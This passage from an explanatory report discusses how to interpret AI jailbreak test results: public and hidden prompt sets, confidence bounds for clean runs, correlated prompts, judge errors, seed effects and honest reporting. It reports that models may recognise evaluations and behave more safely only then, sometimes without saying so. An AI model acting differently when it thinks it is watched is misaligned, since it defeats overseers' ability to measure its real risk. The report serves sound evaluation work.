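Random assignment can still leave one set harder than the other. To measure the difference, the designer should run both sets on a model whose training ended before publication. If that model fails on 5% of the public prompts and 6% of the hidden ones, about one point of the new model's 4-point gap probably comes from difficulty, and about three points need another explanation. The corrected gap usually has a wider margin of error than the original 4-point gap, unless the two models fail on similar prompts.

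A clear gap between the public and hidden scores is a reason not to rely on the public score, though it doesn't show whether a developer tuned the model or the prompts leaked into its training data. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the public score is reliable. If the hidden set contains only techniques that the public set also covers, tuning could lower both failure rates to 2% while the model still failed on 6% of attacks from other categories. Detecting that requires a third set, made of held-out categories.

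*GIM* (2026), a capability benchmark, compared ability scores on public and private questions across 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97. Most differences between the two scores were smaller than the usual standard error, and no model did suspiciously well on the public questions. This is reassuring about that benchmark, but safety prompts may be easier to tune to, since the right response to most of them is to refuse. Ability scores of this kind can also hide an advantage that all the models share on the public questions, because those questions then just look easier.

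### When to retire a set

Test sets lose value with age. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 popular benchmarks on five qualities, including longevity, and found significant risks in every benchmark on at least one. Maple and colleagues reported that most of the public benchmarks had almost no longevity.

Evaluators should stop using a public set for headline scores once the matched check shows a gap that chance and difficulty can't explain. The set can still be useful for practice, or for confirming that a new version of a model hasn't lost old protections. A set also stops being useful for comparing models when nearly every model refuses nearly all of its prompts.

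Hidden test sets also become less reliable with use, because testing exposes them. For an official AILuminate test, MLCommons needs to reach the model through a hosting service or an API. Whoever runs the service or API receives the hidden prompts and could record them. A contract can forbid this, but the designer would have trouble detecting a breach. Scores also reveal information, because a developer who submits many versions can keep the changes that raise the score. Limiting the number of official attempts slows both problems.

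Replacing the whole set at once would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose a hidden set has four blocks of 250 prompts, each with its own attacks, and the designer replaces the oldest block every year. Three-quarters of the prompts then carry over each year, and no block is in use for more than four years. Running the old and new blocks on the same models shows whether the new one is harder. The numbers are illustrative, and a suite that developers use every week would need faster replacement.

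The designer can publish each block after retiring it. Outsiders can then look for duplicates, mislabelled prompts and judging errors in results that people have already relied on, and developers get new practice material. Prompts of any age that would still help somebody build a weapon should go only to approved reviewers.

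## What a clean run or a failure shows

Suppose a new model refuses all 1,000 probes in the illustrative suite, and nobody trained it on the prompts. Its attack success rate is 0%, but a model that occasionally fails could get the same result by luck. The tester can calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure bound

If a model fails on a share p of all possible probes, the chance that it passes n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% upper limit, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

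(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact formula for small medical trials. In their example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with an additional treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 28%, which is lower than the original 31%. But that limit is still high, and Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

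For the illustrative suite, the limit depends on what counts as a trial. If the 1,000 prompts count as independent trials, the limit is 0.3%, but it applies only to the average success rate of these 20 attacks across wordings like the 50 tested for each. Any one attack could still work in up to 5.8% of its wordings, because the tester tried only 50 of them.

Most readers want to know about attacks that aren't in the suite. For that purpose there are only 20 trials, and the 95% upper confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If the designer drew the 20 categories at random from a larger population, up to 13.9% of that population could be weak, meaning that an attack from the category, tested in 50 wordings, would draw at least one harmful response. More wordings can't lower this limit, but a clean run on 100 categories would lower it to 3%.

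Both limits apply only to the population of categories that the designer sampled. Designers tend to include categories they know about, and developers have usually heard of the same ones and trained against them. The share of weak categories among unfamiliar attacks could therefore be well above 13.9%.

### How far a clean run should change a belief

Kaur, whose July 2026 preprint supplied the advice on effective sample sizes earlier, works at APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. She asks how strongly a clean run favours one failure rate over another. Her main examples compare a higher rate with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower one:

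likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

After a clean run, the odds of the higher failure rate are the prior odds times the probability of a clean run at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the run should now give the higher one a 44% chance. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%.

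A clean run is less informative about rare failures because a model that rarely fails would probably pass, as would one that never fails. Kaur calls it false certification when a model passes despite a given failure rate. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a run. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is only 0.5%.

Kaur turns these formulas into sample sizes for different claims. The numbers are independent prompts, all with harmless responses:

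| Claim | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last row. If a suite can't exceed 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't even halve the odds that the model has a failure rate below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger suites.

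She concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The arithmetic is sound, and she acknowledges that the basic bound dates from 1983 and that she assumed the failure rates. Her wording is less careful when she says that AdvBench supports a tenfold shift for a category "with a one percent base rate", because a known rate would not need testing. The columns are rates that a developer wants to rule out. A developer who may choose the column after the test can always pick 1% and report an impressive shift, so developers should choose it before the test, based on how bad the harm is.

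### If the prompts aren't independent

All these sample sizes assume roughly independent prompts. Kaur warns that related prompts make a lucky clean run more likely, but she still counts AdvBench as 520 prompts when she says it meets the first three standards in the 1% column. Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 after merging near-duplicates. If those 207 were independent, AdvBench would meet only the first standard.

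The illustrative suite loses far more. This is how a clean run of its 1,000 prompts looks under three assumptions about the wordings of each attack:

| Correlation between wordings | 95% limit on the average failure rate | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that the rate is 1% and not 0.5%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 0.6% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1.9% | 21% | 31% |
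| ρ = 1 | 13.9% | 82% | 47% |

A clean run would almost settle whether the model is vulnerable if the prompts were independent, but it hardly changes the odds if all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together.

The middle row uses the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends. Putting the effective sample size of 64 into the zero-failure formula would give a limit of 4.6% instead of 1.9%, so this shortcut can be badly wrong. Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean run, so those without a value from another model should use the bottom row.

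### A clean run against a single failure

Kaur's abstract says that a clean run can outweigh a single reproduced failure. These likelihood ratios, converted from her figures, show when that happens with 520 independent prompts:

| Higher rate, compared with half of it | Effect of a clean run on the odds of the higher rate | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
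| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

In the first two rows, a clean run and a single failure both favour the safer model, but the clean run is stronger evidence. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is better than expected. The clean run is stronger and points in the opposite direction from the failure only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur explains this change of direction in the body of the paper. For rarer harms the failure is stronger evidence, and at 0.01% it is almost 26 times as strong on her logarithmic scale.

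A failure that a tester can reproduce is also evidence that the model can produce the harmful output at all. If a confirmed finding would be a false alarm 5% of the time, it raises the odds that the model can produce the output by a factor of 20. For rare harms, a clean run hardly changes those odds.

One failure is poor evidence of how often a model fails. If one of 1,000 independent probes draws a harmful response, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. A developer might delay a release over a single confirmed response that gives instructions for building a weapon, but would want to know the failure rate before delaying it over mildly insulting text.

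### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

An expert who changes each attempt after seeing the last refusal might send 100 probes without success. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the probes depend on one another. A second trial requires another tester who starts without knowing what the first one tried.

One trial can provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a campaign breaks 90% of models with a serious weakness and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to separate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% as strongly. But if the campaign also broke 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would together be weaker evidence than that single one. The value of a test therefore depends on the gap between its success rates on seriously weak and acceptable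 models, which a single attack success rate doesn't show.

To measure the first of those rates, testers need a positive control, a model they know to be weak. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The second rate is harder to measure, but Davies reports that every system tested had been vulnerable, which suggests that the rate can be high for expert campaigns.

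Separate campaigns may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. Two experts who have read the same papers will try many of the same techniques and may overlook the same weakness, so a second failed campaign usually adds less evidence than the first.

### A result belongs to the version tested

Developers build a chatbot by pretraining a model on a huge quantity of text, then post-training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own random seed.

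*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 preprint, measured how much the two seeds affect which attacks work. The researchers took three pretraining runs on each of 25 mixtures of data and post-trained each result twice, which gave them 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the models in pairs:

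| Comparison of two models | Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | Same data, new pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between their failure rates across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| The best of 91 attack templates stays the best | 67% | 27% |
| One template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| A lead of more than 20 points reverses | 0.05% | 8.9% |

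Changing the training data as well lowered the correlation only a little more, to 0.779. Chance differences in pretraining therefore partly determine which attacks work on a model. An attack that a designer includes because it worked best on one model may be mediocre on the next, even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

Attacks can still carry over between models despite this result. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run with the same data. Comparing only the single best of 91 templates is a harsh test, because each template's success rate is based on only 5 to 24 prompts. Even between two models with the same pretraining, the best template differed a third of the time.

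A developer who pretrains a model again should repeat the whole safety test, even if the data and methods are the same. Results should carry over better to an update that keeps the pretrained model, but probably not as well as the first column suggests. The paired models in that column were post-trained on the same examples in a different order, while a real update usually changes the examples.

The largest models in the study had a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and all came from one family. The main judge also misclassified many refusals as harmful help, so the researchers corrected its average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Human labels on four of the models still showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs, so the effect seems real, but its size in large models is unknown.

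### Test prompts and real requests

A suite's success rate differs from the rate of harm among users, which also depends on how many requests are attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and 5% of attacks succeed. Attacks then produce one harmful response per 200,000 requests, or 50 a day for a service that receives ten million requests a day. These figures are illustrative, and few outsiders know how many requests to a real service are attacks.

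Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries from a public collection. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real queries. That gap is unsurprising, since an attack should look different from an ordinary question. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

Even a perfect score can't establish an upper limit on harm in use unless the test prompts are linked to real requests. All the model's failures could involve kinds of prompts that the suite hardly samples but attackers use constantly. Without that link, the score is directional evidence, which can raise or lower an estimate of risk but can't show how much risk remains.

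### Missed harm and false alarms

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In a safety test, the thoroughness of the search depends on the judge.

After a clean run, the only judge errors that matter are missed harms. If the tester knows what share of harmful responses the judge catches, they can divide the upper limit by that share. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks, so a limit of 0.3% would rise to 0.39%. The correction fails if the judge misses every example of one kind of harm.

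People can check the judge by reading responses themselves, but a small sample gives a weak guarantee. If reviewers read 200 of the 1,000 responses at random and find no harm, then by the 3/n rule up to 1.5% of the responses could still be harmful. A tester who wants to report a limit of 0.3% should have people read all 1,000, which is feasible for a suite this small.

A reported failure may be a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human review of 6,642 responses, from four open models under five kinds of attack, that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The reviewers rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Four other judges, tested on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, did only slightly better than chance on average.

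These were unusually hard cases, because every response had already looked harmful to one judge. One of the attacks also made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to err, so the error rate in an ordinary suite should be lower. The study can't show how often judges miss harm, since the reviewers saw no responses that the first judge had judged harmless. But its results are a good reason to have a person read every apparent failure before reporting it.

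### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the user may be testing them. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that associate such remarks with more refusals and higher safety scores. This association alone doesn't show that recognising the test causes the refusal, because a prompt such as a crudely written request for a bomb recipe both looks like a test and deserves a refusal.

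Experiments that try to isolate the cause have produced conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two such experiments. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness of a test raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, the partly public suite discussed earlier. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted such awareness into the reasoning of open models, among other comparisons, and found that it had little effect on their answers.

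The kind of test a model mentions may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks about being tested for ability from remarks about being tested for safety. Refusals were more common with either kind of remark than with none. But when Qwen3-32B answered FORTRESS prompts, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after mentioning an ability test than after mentioning a safety test, according to the abstract. This is also a correlation, so differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap.

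Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested can't rule out that it recognised the test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test.

Kaur points out that if a model recognises the test and then refuses everything, its responses all follow from one decision, so 100,000 prompts give little more evidence than a few. A tester can look for this by sending the same attacks in two settings, one resembling a benchmark and the other ordinary use. A large gap in refusal rates would be a warning, though the change of setting might also make some attacks more persuasive.

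### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. They work at Microsoft, which builds and sells AI systems, but their examples come mainly from academic studies of attacks rather than comparisons with rival products.

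One published comparison breaks the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a newer attack method and 31% for an older one, but the newer method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one was scored on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

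Prompts can also fail to test the violation they are labeled with. In that earlier study, ten prompts were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering them would clearly break the rules in one case, might break them in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe, even though only one of its answers would clearly break the rules.

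Judge errors can create a difference between two equally safe models:

measured rate = share of harm caught × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

In one example from the paper, both models' true rate of harmful responses is 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. If both true rates were 1%, the measured rates would be about 17% and 31%, and nearly all the flagged responses would be false alarms. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

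### When even the direction is unreliable

Detecting a small difference in failure rates takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. If both models receive the same prompts, a correlation of 0.5 between their results would roughly halve the number needed.

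Grouped prompts can make the wrong model look safer. Suppose Model X fails 50 of the illustrative suite's 1,000 probes, all from one attack, and Model Y fails 20, all from another. The difference is 3 percentage points, and a calculation that ignores the groups gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.6 points. Miller gives a standard error that compares the two models probe by probe and allows for groups. Here it is 5.3 points, so with the correction for 20 groups the interval runs from about −8 to 14 points. A different choice of 20 attacks could easily have reversed the models' order.

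The direction would be more credible if the difference appeared across many attacks. If X failed more often than Y on 15 of the 20 attacks, Y failed more often on three, and they tied on two, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

A larger sample won't help if the models' ranking depends on how the tester measures. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when fixed rules judged the responses. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Multi-turn attacks reversed some of Cisco's single-prompt rankings, and tuning to public prompts can put the weaker of two models ahead. Testing one version of a model can misrepresent its training method. In the pretraining-seed study, comparing two data mixtures using one model for each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the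 time.

A buyer should treat a ranking of two models as unsettled if the models had different numbers of attempts, if nobody checked the judge on both models' responses, or if a few attacks produced most of the gap between their scores.

### Two ways to report the same clean run

Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries, including the number of trials, what counts as a trial and the claim that the result supports. Developers publish much less. In the nine documents she reviewed, only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm.

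A short statement can still include what most buyers need. Here are two reports of the illustrative suite's clean run, with invented details:

| Overclaiming statement | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| We tested the model against 1,000 attacks. | We tested one version of the model, with its usual filters on, against 20 attacks. Each came from a different category and had 50 wordings. We sent each wording once, as a single prompt in English. |
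| It resisted every attack. | Our automatic judge marked none of the 1,000 responses as harmful. Two people then read all of them and agreed. |
| Its failure rate is below 0.3%. | For other wordings of these 20 attacks, the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If we had drawn the categories at random, up to 13.9% of similar categories could still be weak. We chose them ourselves, so the share could be higher. |
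| Attackers can't get past its safeguards. | We did not test conversations, other languages or attackers who adapt to refusals. We also don't know whether the model recognised the test. |
| It is safe to release. | The result makes us less worried about these 20 attacks. It sets no limit on harm in use, and we will repeat the test after each update. |

If one attack had worked in all 50 wordings, the overclaiming version would probably be that the model was "95% safe". The supported version would be that one of the 20 attacks worked in every wording tried, and that the share of similar categories with such a weakness could be from 0.1% to 25%. It would also include whether the developer had fixed the weakness and tested the fix with new attacks from the same category.
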